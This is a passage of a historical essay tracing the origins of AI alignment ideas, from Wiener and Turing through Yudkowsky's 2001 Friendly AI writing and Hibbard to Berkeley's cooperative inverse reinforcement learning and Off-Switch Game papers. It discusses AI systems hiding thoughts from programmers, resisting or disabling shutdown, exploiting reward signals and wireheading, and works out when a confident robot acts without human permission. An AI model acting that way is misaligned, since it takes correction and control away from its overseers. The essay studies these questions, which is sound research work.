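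Much of this is a clear early statement of the easier half of reflective stability, that an agent able to change its goals will keep them. A Friendly AI would predict that adding unFriendly content to its goals would lead to unFriendly events, so it would not add any. Yudkowsky also rejected the obvious alternative of making part of the AI's code unmodifiable. Lenat had done this in Eurisko, sealing off a small "meta-level" of code from the rest of the program after Eurisko's rules began to exploit its scoring system. Yudkowsky thought this would probably work in the early stages of any AI but not in the long run, because if an AI no longer wanted to be Friendly, the effort to make it Friendly would already have failed.

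But his notion of stability is looser than the later one. He wanted the AI to keep revising the supergoals its programmers gave it, since those might be wrong, and to end up with the same ones whichever team had built it. The result would be "not a Friendly AI, but the Friendly AI". The 2013 workshop paper is about a narrower problem, how an agent can have grounds for trusting a successor that shares its goal.

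Yudkowsky came closest to that harder problem in his discussion of unity of will. He argued that a young Friendly AI would recommend safeguards for another new, untested AI. Since it has no bias in its own favour, it should recommend the same safeguards for itself. It should also be suspicious of its future self. If it knows only that a future version believes it should hide its thoughts from the programmers, that version has more likely gone wrong than found a good reason. The present AI should therefore help build a record of its thoughts that the later version could not tamper with.

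These sections of the 2001 text address trust between an AI and its successor, but their answer is a statistical judgement backed up by an outside check. The 2013 paper approaches the question through mathematical logic. The 2001 sections do not discuss what an agent could prove about a cleverer successor, or suggest that this question would run into difficulties in logic.

The same pages contain the sentence that sounds most like corrigibility. Yudkowsky expected an AI that understood the reasons for transparency to work out related rules for itself, such as "Don't disable the interface that lets programmers make changes to the AI". The problem and the desired behaviour are very close to those in the later papers. But he admitted that an AI that was no longer Friendly probably would not care about such rules. To protect against later failures, he relied mainly on the AI's consent, given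 while its goals were still good, whereas corrigibility is supposed to hold even when the AI has an incentive to resist, which it may have from the start.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition as value learning

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should act on the wishes people would have if they were better informed and had thought longer, but only where those wishes converge.

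In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, and Fred would have asked for that box if he had known. Giving him box A would follow his instruction but would not help him. The essay's next question is what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. Fred would have to learn a great deal before he had any view on this, so the AI would have to predict the views of someone very unlike the real Fred.

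The essay shares a starting point with value learning, because neither has programmers write human values in by hand. Yudkowsky also clearly rejected literal obedience. But value learning is about inferring values from evidence, while the essay's central proposal is about what to do once they are known. Someone who already knew what Fred wanted could use the proposal to decide which of his wishes should count. It does not explain how to tell, from watching Fred choose boxes, whether he wanted the diamond or just liked box A, so a reader who treats the essay as an early theory of value learning has to supply that method.

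The 2001 text comes closer to one in its discussion of "shapers", the causes behind people's moral judgements. A programmer may call something moral partly because of a sound principle and partly because of a false belief. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep the principle, correct the belief and work out what the programmer should have said. Elsewhere he imagined a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI that understood this could choose the safer side without deciding between the factions' values.

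Fred's mistake about the boxes is the same kind of case, so the 2004 essay seems to develop the earlier discussion of shapers. Learning values from fallible people also involves separating what they want from what they wrongly believe, so the essay anticipates the aim of value learning. But it doesn't anticipate the method, because neither account includes a procedure for making that separation from evidence, only examples where the answer is already known.

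### Yudkowsky's disavowal

On his website, Yudkowsky tells visitors to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'", and adds, "I do not share his opinions." The page is undated, but it calls his employer the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so this version must be from 2013 or later.

The cutoff includes *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001) but not the 2004 essay or the 2008 chapter. The page lists the chapter among Yudkowsky's popular essays. It doesn't identify any specific idea from 2001 as wrong, and the only reason it gives for the cutoff is that he had been online since he was young. He could have changed his mind about external reference semantics, about the AI's ability to converge on one correct morality, or mainly about opinions unrelated to this text.

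Yudkowsky therefore concedes less in his disavowal than he may seem to. Whether the 2001 text contains an argument depends on its wording, not on whether he still agrees with his earlier self. He may also have kept using some of its ideas, since people often keep parts of work that they reject as a whole.

Using Yudkowsky's later papers to interpret his early ones is risky. Skinner similarly criticized historians who treat Locke's politics as a single body of liberal thought, although Locke took an authoritarian position in his early works and at thirty would have rejected his own later views. We can't settle the meaning of an ambiguous sentence from 2001 by pointing out that Yudkowsky co-wrote *Corrigibility* thirteen years later.

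The notice may also have affected who read the text. A researcher who visited Yudkowsky's website after 2013 would have learned that he no longer agreed with the 2001 text and found a link to the Oxford chapter instead.

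## Who had similar ideas before or alongside the Singularity Institute?

Some ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* had been in print for decades by 2001. A later researcher could have taken them from an older article and written something that resembled Yudkowsky's text just as closely. Yudkowsky may also have come up with these ideas without having read the earlier work.

### Turing and Wiener

On 15 May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk on BBC radio called "Can Digital Computers Think?" Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, worked from the BBC's transcript. Turing discussed the objection, which goes back to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He agreed that a machine does what we order, but said we need not know what the consequences will be. He also expected that programming a machine to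 think would be much like teaching.

In the same talk, Turing said that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought our species would still feel humbled. He assumed the switch would work. The later papers on shutdown start from the possibility that a machine would have a reason to prevent it, so a researcher could get the idea of switching machines off from Turing, but not the problem of machines resisting it.

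Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came much closer to the later research. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) wrote that checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that such machines can act on strategies their makers don't understand, and faster than anyone can follow. In one of his examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

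Norbert Wiener concluded that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The Berkeley group later quoted this warning when it introduced value alignment. But Wiener limited the warning to machines so fast, and with such irrevocable effects, that we can't step in once they have started.

Wiener's concern about the off switch was also about speed. He thought we might not know when to turn a machine off until it was too late, and he compared us to a patient whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't feel the position of his legs. In this scenario, the machine does nothing to stop us from turning it off. Wiener also feared that very capable machines would come to dominate people, as a clever Greek slave might have dominated a duller Roman master, but he did not work out why a machine with an ordinary goal would resist being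 switched off.

Wiener therefore stated the problem of value alignment in *Science* 41 years before *Creating Friendly AI*, so anyone who wanted a respectable source for it could cite him. His only method for getting a machine's purpose right was to think harder about it beforehand.

### A robot that refuses to delete your files

Academic computer scientists were writing about the safety of software agents before the Singularity Institute existed. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, issued a "call to arms" at an AI conference. The title refers to science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their examples, a user tells a program to bring disk usage below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up.

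Weld and Etzioni gave the agent two kinds of constraint. Under a "dont-disturb" constraint, whatever satisfied a condition when the plan began must still satisfy it after every step. A "restore" constraint is weaker, because the condition only has to hold again at the end. For example, the agent may decompress a file to search it if it compresses the file again afterwards. The user's orders override restore constraints but not dont-disturb constraints.

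Before adding a step to its plan, the agent checks whether the step would break a dont-disturb constraint. Suppose the constraint protects every file that has no backup on tape, and the agent is considering deleting such a file. It can back the file up first or look for another way to free space. If it can do neither, it refuses the order.

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about its world, that nothing else changes it, and that actions have predictable effects. They did not claim to have found the right way to formalise harm, and they ended with a long list of open questions.

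Weld and Etzioni's approach requires people to write down in advance what the agent must leave alone, which is nearly the opposite of value learning. It also isn't an early form of corrigibility, since the planner never considers changing its own constraints. But it was a specific design with a working procedure, seven years before Yudkowsky told Foresight readers that he had "the first specific proposal" for a benevolent AI. He could reply that he was aiming at much more than avoiding damage. He also complained in 2001 that almost all existing discussion was about "Asimov Laws" and ways of restraining AIs. He rejected that approach, and would probably have put Weld and Etzioni's design in the same category.

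### Working out the reward from the behaviour

None of these authors had a way for a machine to find out what people want. Stuart Russell supplied the beginnings of one, for other reasons. He posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), a three-page paper for a conference on learning theory. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward and the machine learns the behaviour that earns the most of it. Russell asked instead how to infer the reward from the behaviour. The answer would help scientists study people and animals, whose rewards nobody can observe directly, and help machines learn a task from a demonstration.

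The idea has roots outside AI. Russell cites research on animal conditioning and a 1978 article in which the economist Thomas Sargent estimated labour demand by assuming rational expectations. Economists had long tried to infer people's preferences from their choices.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then gave methods for doing this. Ng and Russell presented it at a Stanford conference that ended on 2 July 2000, the month the Singularity Institute was founded.

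Suppose a commuter walks to work along the river, which takes 25 minutes, although the main road would take 15. If she knows both routes, the river is probably worth at least ten extra minutes of walking to her. But a reward of zero for everything also fits her choice, because then no route is better than any other. Ng and Russell therefore needed extra rules to choose among the many rewards that could explain the same behaviour.

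Their methods also assume that the observed behaviour is the best the person could do. If the commuter wrongly believes that the main road is closed and takes the river route, the program will infer that she likes rivers. Yudkowsky's 2001 text discusses mistaken beliefs at length but has no procedure for inferring values from behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning did not come from *Creating Friendly AI*, which was published later. When Russell's group used the method years later to study value alignment, Russell was returning to a problem he had posed himself.

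### Hibbard's machines that love people

Bill Hibbard, the Wisconsin computer scientist who criticised the *Guidelines*, set out his own proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard 2001), a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*. The column is in the first issue of that year's volume, so it probably appeared slightly before Yudkowsky's April draft. It summarised a draft book that Hibbard had already put online.

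Hibbard thought Asimov's laws would fail because laws are always ambiguous, and he imagined a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He wanted to give machines an emotion instead, "unconditional love for all humans". Programmers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recognition permanently into more powerful machines as their source of reward. These machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and be rewarded according to those predictions.

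He saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he suggested modelling it on a mother who values each of her children. He also thought it would be very dangerous to give machines any values that served their own interests.

Hibbard arguably proposed an early version of value learning. His machine learns from evidence what makes people happy, and he described the procedure for this more fully than Yudkowsky did. But programmers fix the result before the powerful machine starts work, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep treating its supergoals as possibly wrong. Hibbard also relied heavily on happiness, although people value some things that make them unhappy, such as knowing the truth about an illness.

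Yudkowsky and Hibbard were arguing on the SL4 mailing list by December 2002. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a Friendly AI had to remain stable even if it could modify itself completely. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind a fragile kind of reinforcement learning that did not use a simulation to connect actions with their later effects.

Yudkowsky made his best-known objection in the 2006 draft of his Oxford chapter, where he asked whether Hibbard's AI would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. A system trained on examples learns whatever feature separates them, which may not be the one its trainers had in mind. If all the happy people in the examples are smiling, the system may learn to recognise smiles. A powerful machine could then produce smiling shapes far more easily than it could make anyone happy. In his blog post *Magical Categories*,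 Yudkowsky wrote that he was not attacking a straw man, since Hibbard had gone on to write a book about the idea.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) protested that he had never proposed the kind of neural network that failed in Yudkowsky's example, a story about a US Army experiment. He added that reinforcement learning is a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, so it doesn't commit anyone to a particular algorithm. Yudkowsky answered that the problem affected this kind of learning in general, and that Hibbard could always appeal to some better algorithm without saying what it was. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had shown only that particular crude systems would fail, such as one that couldn't tell a human from a smiley.

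Hibbard was surely right that a super-intelligent machine could tell the difference, but that doesn't answer the objection. The machine would have no reason to act on the difference if its reward was the same in both cases.

Six years later he gave up the proposal because of another flaw. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admitted that even an AI that recognized human happiness perfectly would get the most reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He described this as a case of a general problem that Marcus Hutter had discussed in a 2005 book and Daniel Dewey in *Learning What to Value*. He declared the smiley-face argument moot and said that his new paper superseded the proposal.

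Authors rarely name the error in their own early text as plainly as Hibbard did, and Yudkowsky did not do so in his own disavowal. Others had noticed something very like Hibbard's error much earlier. In the June 2006 debate, one participant objected that an AI could find the pleasure centres in human brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that there is a kind of happiness other than drug-induced ecstasy. Yudkowsky's 2001 example of an AI offering to rewire its programmer's brain makes a point similar to the participant's objection.

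Hibbard credited neither of these. He did cite Dewey, whose paper is on MIRI's publication list, so the Institute may have indirectly helped change his mind. But he did not say what convinced him, so by the grades set out earlier, the Institute's influence is possible rather than documented.

Hibbard still hoped that machines could learn what people value. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he told Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, that the Institute was too pessimistic about this. He argued that people are good at learning the values of those they have been close to for a long time, and that much more intelligent machines should be able to do it too.

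Both 2001 proposals eventually appeared in a reference list in an academic journal. Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Corrigendum* (2015) corrected the references of their survey of responses to the risks of advanced AI, and the new list includes Hibbard's column, his 2012 note and *Creating Friendly AI*. However, Kaj Sotala worked at MIRI, so the list is poor evidence that academics elsewhere knew of either proposal.

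### What Yudkowsky cited in 2001

The reference list in the surviving copy of *Creating Friendly AI* has twenty items.

| Subject | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 6 | Isaac Asimov, Greg Egan, Terry Pratchett |
| Nanotechnology and dangerous technologies | 6 | Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*; a 1946 report on whether nuclear bombs could ignite the atmosphere |
| Evolution and human psychology | 5 | *The Adapted Mind*; Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how people make decisions |
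| AI | 2 | Lenat on Eurisko; Yudkowsky's own *General Intelligence and Seed AI* |
| Politics | 1 | Machiavelli's *The Prince* |

Lenat's article is the only AI research by anyone else. Turing's talk is missing, and so are Wiener, Weld and Etzioni, and Russell's two papers. In a separate reading list in the appendix, Yudkowsky put only two items under the heading for web pages specifically about Friendly AI: J. Storrs Hall's "Ethics for Machines" and Peter Voss's criticism of it.

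The list gives an incomplete picture of his reading. He said that he referred to *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences* whenever possible, so that readers would only need to buy or borrow one book. In his glossary, he also explains Turing's proof about the limits of computation but refers readers to a popular book by Douglas Hofstadter instead of to Turing.

Later editing also makes the list less reliable. Besides the entries dated after 2001, the copy has links to web pages archived in July 2011. In the glossary, the novelists Larry Niven and Spider Robinson have academic-style citations that still include Amazon links, so an editor may have turned Yudkowsky's web links into formal references. Archived copies of the original web pages would be better evidence of what he cited at the time. Still, an editor tidying up references would be more likely to add Wiener than to delete him,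 so the names missing from this copy were probably missing in 2001 too.

### Was the Institute rediscovering things?

Yudkowsky certainly repeated part of Wiener's argument. In 2001 he described an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. This is similar to Wiener's bottle factory example, but on a larger scale. However, Yudkowsky called such cases "Devil's Contract" scenarios, a reference to folklore, and Wiener had taken several of his own examples from tales about magic that follows instructions too literally. Yudkowsky could have got the idea from such stories without having read Wiener in *Science*.

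He and Hibbard also had sources in common. Both discussed and rejected Asimov's laws. Both responded to a *Wired* article in which the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up dangerous technologies, and both thought this could not work for AI. Since they were reading the same things in the same year, it is unsurprising that they both decided to give machines good motives rather than rules. This looks like one of Merton's multiples, although they could have come across each other's ideas on a mailing list before either published.

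External reference semantics is harder to trace to an older source. Wiener warned that people might put the wrong purpose into a machine, but he did not suggest that the machine should allow for this. Weld and Etzioni's agent always treats its constraints as correct, and Hibbard's machine does the same with its reward. The Institute does not seem to have been repeating any of them on this point.

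Inverse reinforcement learning comes close to this idea in a different way. A program that uses it is uncertain about a person's reward and treats that person's behaviour as evidence. In the 1998 and 2000 papers, the program only has to discover the reward. If a programmer also tells the program to pursue whatever the person's reward turns out to be, it has a goal it might be wrong about and a reason to keep watching the person. By July 2000, a researcher could have reached this design by combining Wiener's warning with Russell's method, without help from the Singularity Institute.

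## Did Berkeley's work on value alignment draw on Friendly AI?

In 2016, Russell combined Wiener's warning with his own method, working with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, all at the University of California, Berkeley. The two papers they wrote that year are a good test of whether Friendly AI reached academic computer science, because they come from outside MIRI and the second makes an argument very close to one Yudkowsky made in 2001.

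### A game in which only the human knows the reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person and infers the person's reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in aligning a machine by having it pursue that reward as its own. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the goal of satisfying the person instead.

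The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person is just doing the task as well as possible. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher. A better teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. The robot should also be able to ask what the buttons do.

They therefore described the situation as a game with two players, a human and a robot. At the start, a state of the world and a value θ (theta), which determines what the human wants, are drawn at random. Both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human sees which one was drawn. At every step, both choose an action, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Because they share this reward, the robot gains by learning what the human wants and the human gains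 by teaching it, so nobody has to program these motives separately.

In one example, the robot helps make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she likes staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. For any θ, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), while the mixed choice is worth 51 in total. The mixed choice is better when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

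So acting like an expert is not always the best way to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulation with 500 random sets of rewards, where a program playing the human steered a robot around a grid and the robot then continued alone. The robot learned more from routes chosen to be informative than from routes chosen to earn the most reward, on all three of their measures. No real people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would teach this way.

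They also proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its current beliefs about θ, not the full history of the game. This makes the game much easier to solve than most cooperative games with hidden information, though solving it can still be very hard.

### What the first paper cites

The current version of the paper lists 26 works, and none is a publication of the Singularity Institute or MIRI. It opens with Wiener's 1960 warning about the purpose we put into a machine, which it describes as one of the earliest explanations of the problem. For its method, it cites Russell's 1998 paper, Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, and later work that built on them. Most of the other references are to research on robots, teaching and games. A few are about employers and employees, including Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B".

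Their example of a badly chosen reward comes from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. If a vacuum robot earns points for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Russell therefore did not need Friendly AI writing to learn that machines can exploit the goals they are given.

The only work on the list about superintelligence is Bostrom's 2014 book. The paper cites it once, on the first page, for the long-term importance of value alignment. This looks like a routine citation and is weak evidence of where the game came from. The paperclips may also come from the book, because Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that turns everything into paperclips. But the paper doesn't explain the choice, and by 2016 the reference could have come from almost anywhere.

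The acknowledgements list only institutions and funders. If a colleague suggested the idea over lunch, the paper does not record it.

### A robot that can disable its off switch

In the second paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the human can turn the robot off, but the robot can prevent it. The paper reduces this situation to one decision. It appeared at a conference in 2017.

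The robot is considering an action worth some amount U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot wants whatever is best for her and has three options. It can act at once without consulting her. It can tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

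Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U, and E is the average according to the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the robot's best alternative, either acting at once or switching itself off. If Δ is positive, the robot leaves the switch alone.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. (All numbers here and in the table are invented.) Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

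| What the robot believes | How often the human errs | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of +10, 20% chance of −20 | Never | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 80% chance of +10, 20% chance of −20 | 10% of the time | 4 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Certainly +10 | Never | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Certainly +10 | 10% of the time | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes, and is always positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compared this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value. The robot learns from the human's decision about the switch whether the action is good.

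The last row of the table shows how this can fail. A robot that is certain of the action's value has nothing to learn from the human, so her mistakes can only do harm. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch, because the car has good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

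They studied human error mainly through a model in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In that case

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The first part is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when the human's choice depends more on how good the action is. π′ measures this dependence. The second part is the loss the robot would expect if something overruled its best guess at random, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules it. A bolt of lightning could also switch the robot off, but the robot would learn nothing about the action from it, so the first part would be zero and the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed.

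The bell curve is assumed only for convenience. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) let the robot have any beliefs and let the human make the wrong choice with some fixed probability, as in the table. They found that the robot's decision depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each case.

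### What the second paper cites

Two of the 13 references in *The Off-Switch Game* are works that MIRI lists among its own publications: *Corrigibility*, by Soares and his co-authors, and Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that *Corrigibility* introduced the shutdown problem, and they call their own model "similar in spirit". To motivate the question, they cite Turing's 1951 broadcast, Omohundro's 2008 argument that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, and a 2016 article by Russell. They cite nothing from 2001 to 2004.

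Yudkowsky does appear in the bibliography as a co-author of *Corrigibility*, but the Berkeley authors cited that paper for an approach they wanted to improve on. In it, Soares and his co-authors had tried to make an agent indifferent to whether someone switched it off. The Berkeley paper identifies uncertainty as the key difference between the two approaches, because its robot treats its estimate of what people want as possibly wrong.

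If the authors had known the 2001 passage on uncertain supergoals, this would have been the natural place to mention it. They were presenting uncertainty as an alternative to the approach in a paper Yudkowsky had co-written, and he had argued for uncertainty himself fourteen years before that paper appeared at a workshop. They might have left the passage out to save space or to avoid citing a web document, but it seems more likely that they didn't know about it.

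People much closer to MIRI seem not to have made the connection either. Wängberg and colleagues began their paper at a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local events MIRI supported. They sorted proposals for corrigibility into four kinds: making the agent indifferent to shutdown, keeping it unaware that it could be shut down, making it prefer being off, and making it uncertain about its goal. For the last kind, they cited only the two Berkeley papers.

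### The same argument, fifteen years apart

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI with uncertain supergoals should let its programmers change them, since their wish to do so is evidence that the goals are wrong. The "key insight" Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe is that a robot will want to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about the value of the outcome and treats the human's actions as evidence about that value. Both describe the same mechanism with the same consequence, except that one involves editing goals and the other pressing a switch.

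Yudkowsky and the Berkeley researchers also both warned that uncertainty achieves nothing by itself. Yudkowsky warned about numbers that programmers merely call probabilities. The Berkeley researchers observed that if a robot can never learn more about its reward, it can replace its uncertainty with an average and behave exactly as before, so the uncertainty matters only if the robot can learn from a person's reaction.

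The match is close, but two people could easily have reached this point separately, because it is correct and anyone who works through the problem carefully is likely to come across it. The two texts share no obvious errors that would point to copying. Both arguments start with a person who knows the right answer, which is unrealistic but is the simplest case to begin with. The Berkeley paper uses none of the distinctive vocabulary of 2001, such as "supergoal" or "external reference semantics". It does use the word "corrigible", which it credits to Soares and his co-authors.

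The theorem gives a general proof of what had been argued from examples. It holds for any belief the robot might have about a single action, as long as the human is rational. The formula can also be used to calculate how much human error is too much for the robot to defer. In the example with an 80% chance of +10, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 8 − 12e, where e is the probability that the human errs, so the robot defers unless the human is wrong more than a third of the time.

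The 2001 text was vague about what happens as the robot becomes more confident, but we can calculate it for this example. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time and the action is still worth either +10 or −20. If the robot gives the action a probability p of being good, acting has an expected value of 30p − 20 and waiting has an expected value of 11p − 2. These are equal when p is 18/19, so a robot that is more than about 95% sure the action is good will act without waiting for permission.

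Yudkowsky expected and wanted something like this in a mature AI. The Berkeley researchers worried more about a robot with unjustified confidence, since it would be hard to correct. But they also showed that designers can't solve this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because then it can't tell which actions are worth proposing and is of little use.

"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges a limitation that matters for both versions of the argument. In the game, the robot can learn about the action only from the human with the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to act.

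### What Russell knew, and when

Russell was interested in the consequences of advanced AI before the Singularity Institute existed. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recalls that the first edition of his textbook with Norvig, published in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" The section raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion.

Russell had certainly come across Friendly AI by the third edition of his textbook with Norvig. An encyclopedia article, *Friendly artificial intelligence*, quotes the textbook's account of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. According to Russell and Norvig, Yudkowsky wanted designers to build in friendliness from the start, but also to recognise that their designs might be flawed and that the robot would change over time. They concluded that the challenge was "mechanism design", economists' term for setting up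 rules that lead to good outcomes when people follow their own interests. At least one of Yudkowsky's readers objected that Yudkowsky had not said this.

The first Berkeley paper cites this edition of the textbook, which in turn cites Yudkowsky. But the paper refers to the book for the vacuum robot, not for Friendly AI. We don't know whether Russell or Norvig wrote the passage on Friendly AI, although the book carries both their names.

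The passage is good evidence of contact with Friendly AI writing, but it leaves out the most important idea here, which is that the machine should also know its designers may have made a mistake and should take a person's objection as evidence. In the textbook's account, the designers know they may be wrong, but it doesn't say the machine should. Russell and Norvig were more interested in keeping an AI friendly as it changes, which is closer to reflective stability than to value learning. Russell would not have got the off-switch argument from Yudkowsky's chapter as the textbook summarised it.

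Russell says he became convinced in 2013 that the risk from superintelligent AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November, he told a London audience that superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in human history. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had not yet come out, so it can't have convinced him. He writes that the people already worrying about superhuman AI around 2010 were "mostly outsiders", which fits Yudkowsky and his colleagues, although Russell does not name them there or say who persuaded him.

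Russell does cite Yudkowsky in the notes to the chapter where he sets out his own approach. In one note, he says that Yudkowsky's 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes "the same point" as he does, referring to its argument that programming a few great moral principles into an AI would be a sure road to ruin. In the same note, he compares the essay's proposal with the first of his three principles for beneficial AI, that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences.

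This is probably the clearest acknowledgement of an early Friendly AI text by anyone in the Berkeley group. But Russell describes a resemblance without saying that the essay influenced the papers, and the acknowledgement appeared three years after them. He might have read the essay long before 2016 or first come across it while writing the book.

Russell's second principle is that the machine should start out uncertain about what people want. If he had used Yudkowsky's 2001 text, we would expect him to mention it here. His notes on uncertainty about preferences refer instead to the game theorist John Harsanyi, a late colleague at Berkeley, and to a 1979 paper by Richard Cyert and Morris de Groot on people who learn their own preferences. Russell thought that most AI researchers had ignored such uncertainty, with the obvious exception of those who study how to elicit people's preferences.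 He cited Craig Boutilier's work from 2003 and a 2014 paper by Alan Fern and colleagues on digital assistants as examples.

The paper by Fern and colleagues is especially relevant because both Berkeley papers cite it too. It describes an assistant that doesn't know the user's goal, infers it from what the user does and helps to achieve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a special case of their game, and say the main difference is that the human in their game can choose to teach. So they credited existing academic research on helping someone whose goal is unknown.

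Russell's notes don't cite *Creating Friendly AI*, which is more significant than it would be for most academics because he was willing to cite self-published work, including the 2004 essay and several MIRI technical reports. He also cared about early sources, and traced the worry about AI and human survival back to an 1847 article in a journal called the *Primitive Expounder*. So he would probably have credited the 2001 text if he remembered taking an idea from it, though he could still have got the idea from someone who had read it.

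### Dewey's value learners

MIRI's own circle had a mathematical version of value learning five years before Berkeley's. Daniel Dewey presented it in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong basis for a very capable agent, because such an agent wants to maximise its reward and this may not be what people want. He proposed agents that start out not knowing which utility function they should maximise. (A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is.)

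A value learner assigns probabilities to many possible utility functions based on the evidence so far, and scores a possible future by averaging over them. For example, a gardening robot that is unsure whether its owner wants a neat lawn or wild flowers would weigh both possibilities before it started mowing, and would give more weight to one if the owner complained.

Dewey's proposal is closer to the Berkeley papers than anything in the 2001 text because it represents uncertainty about the goal mathematically, but important differences remain. Dewey's designers have to tell the agent what counts as evidence about the right utility function, and a mistake there could teach it the wrong values. In the Berkeley game, the evidence comes from a model of how people act on what they want. The human is also a player who can decide to teach, while Dewey's agent learns from its interactions with the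 world in general.

Neither Berkeley paper cites Dewey, but Wängberg and colleagues cite him for the idea that a machine could learn its utility function instead of having its designers program it in advance. Their paper shows that in 2017 someone who knew both lines of research could easily cite them together.

The community also traced value learning to Dewey rather than Yudkowsky. The entry *Value learning* on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong says that Dewey suggested it in 2011, and treats *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as one of several earlier ways to give an AI human values. The entry also compares Dewey's agent to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent. The comparison suggests that the mathematics drew more on Hutter's work than on the 2001 text.

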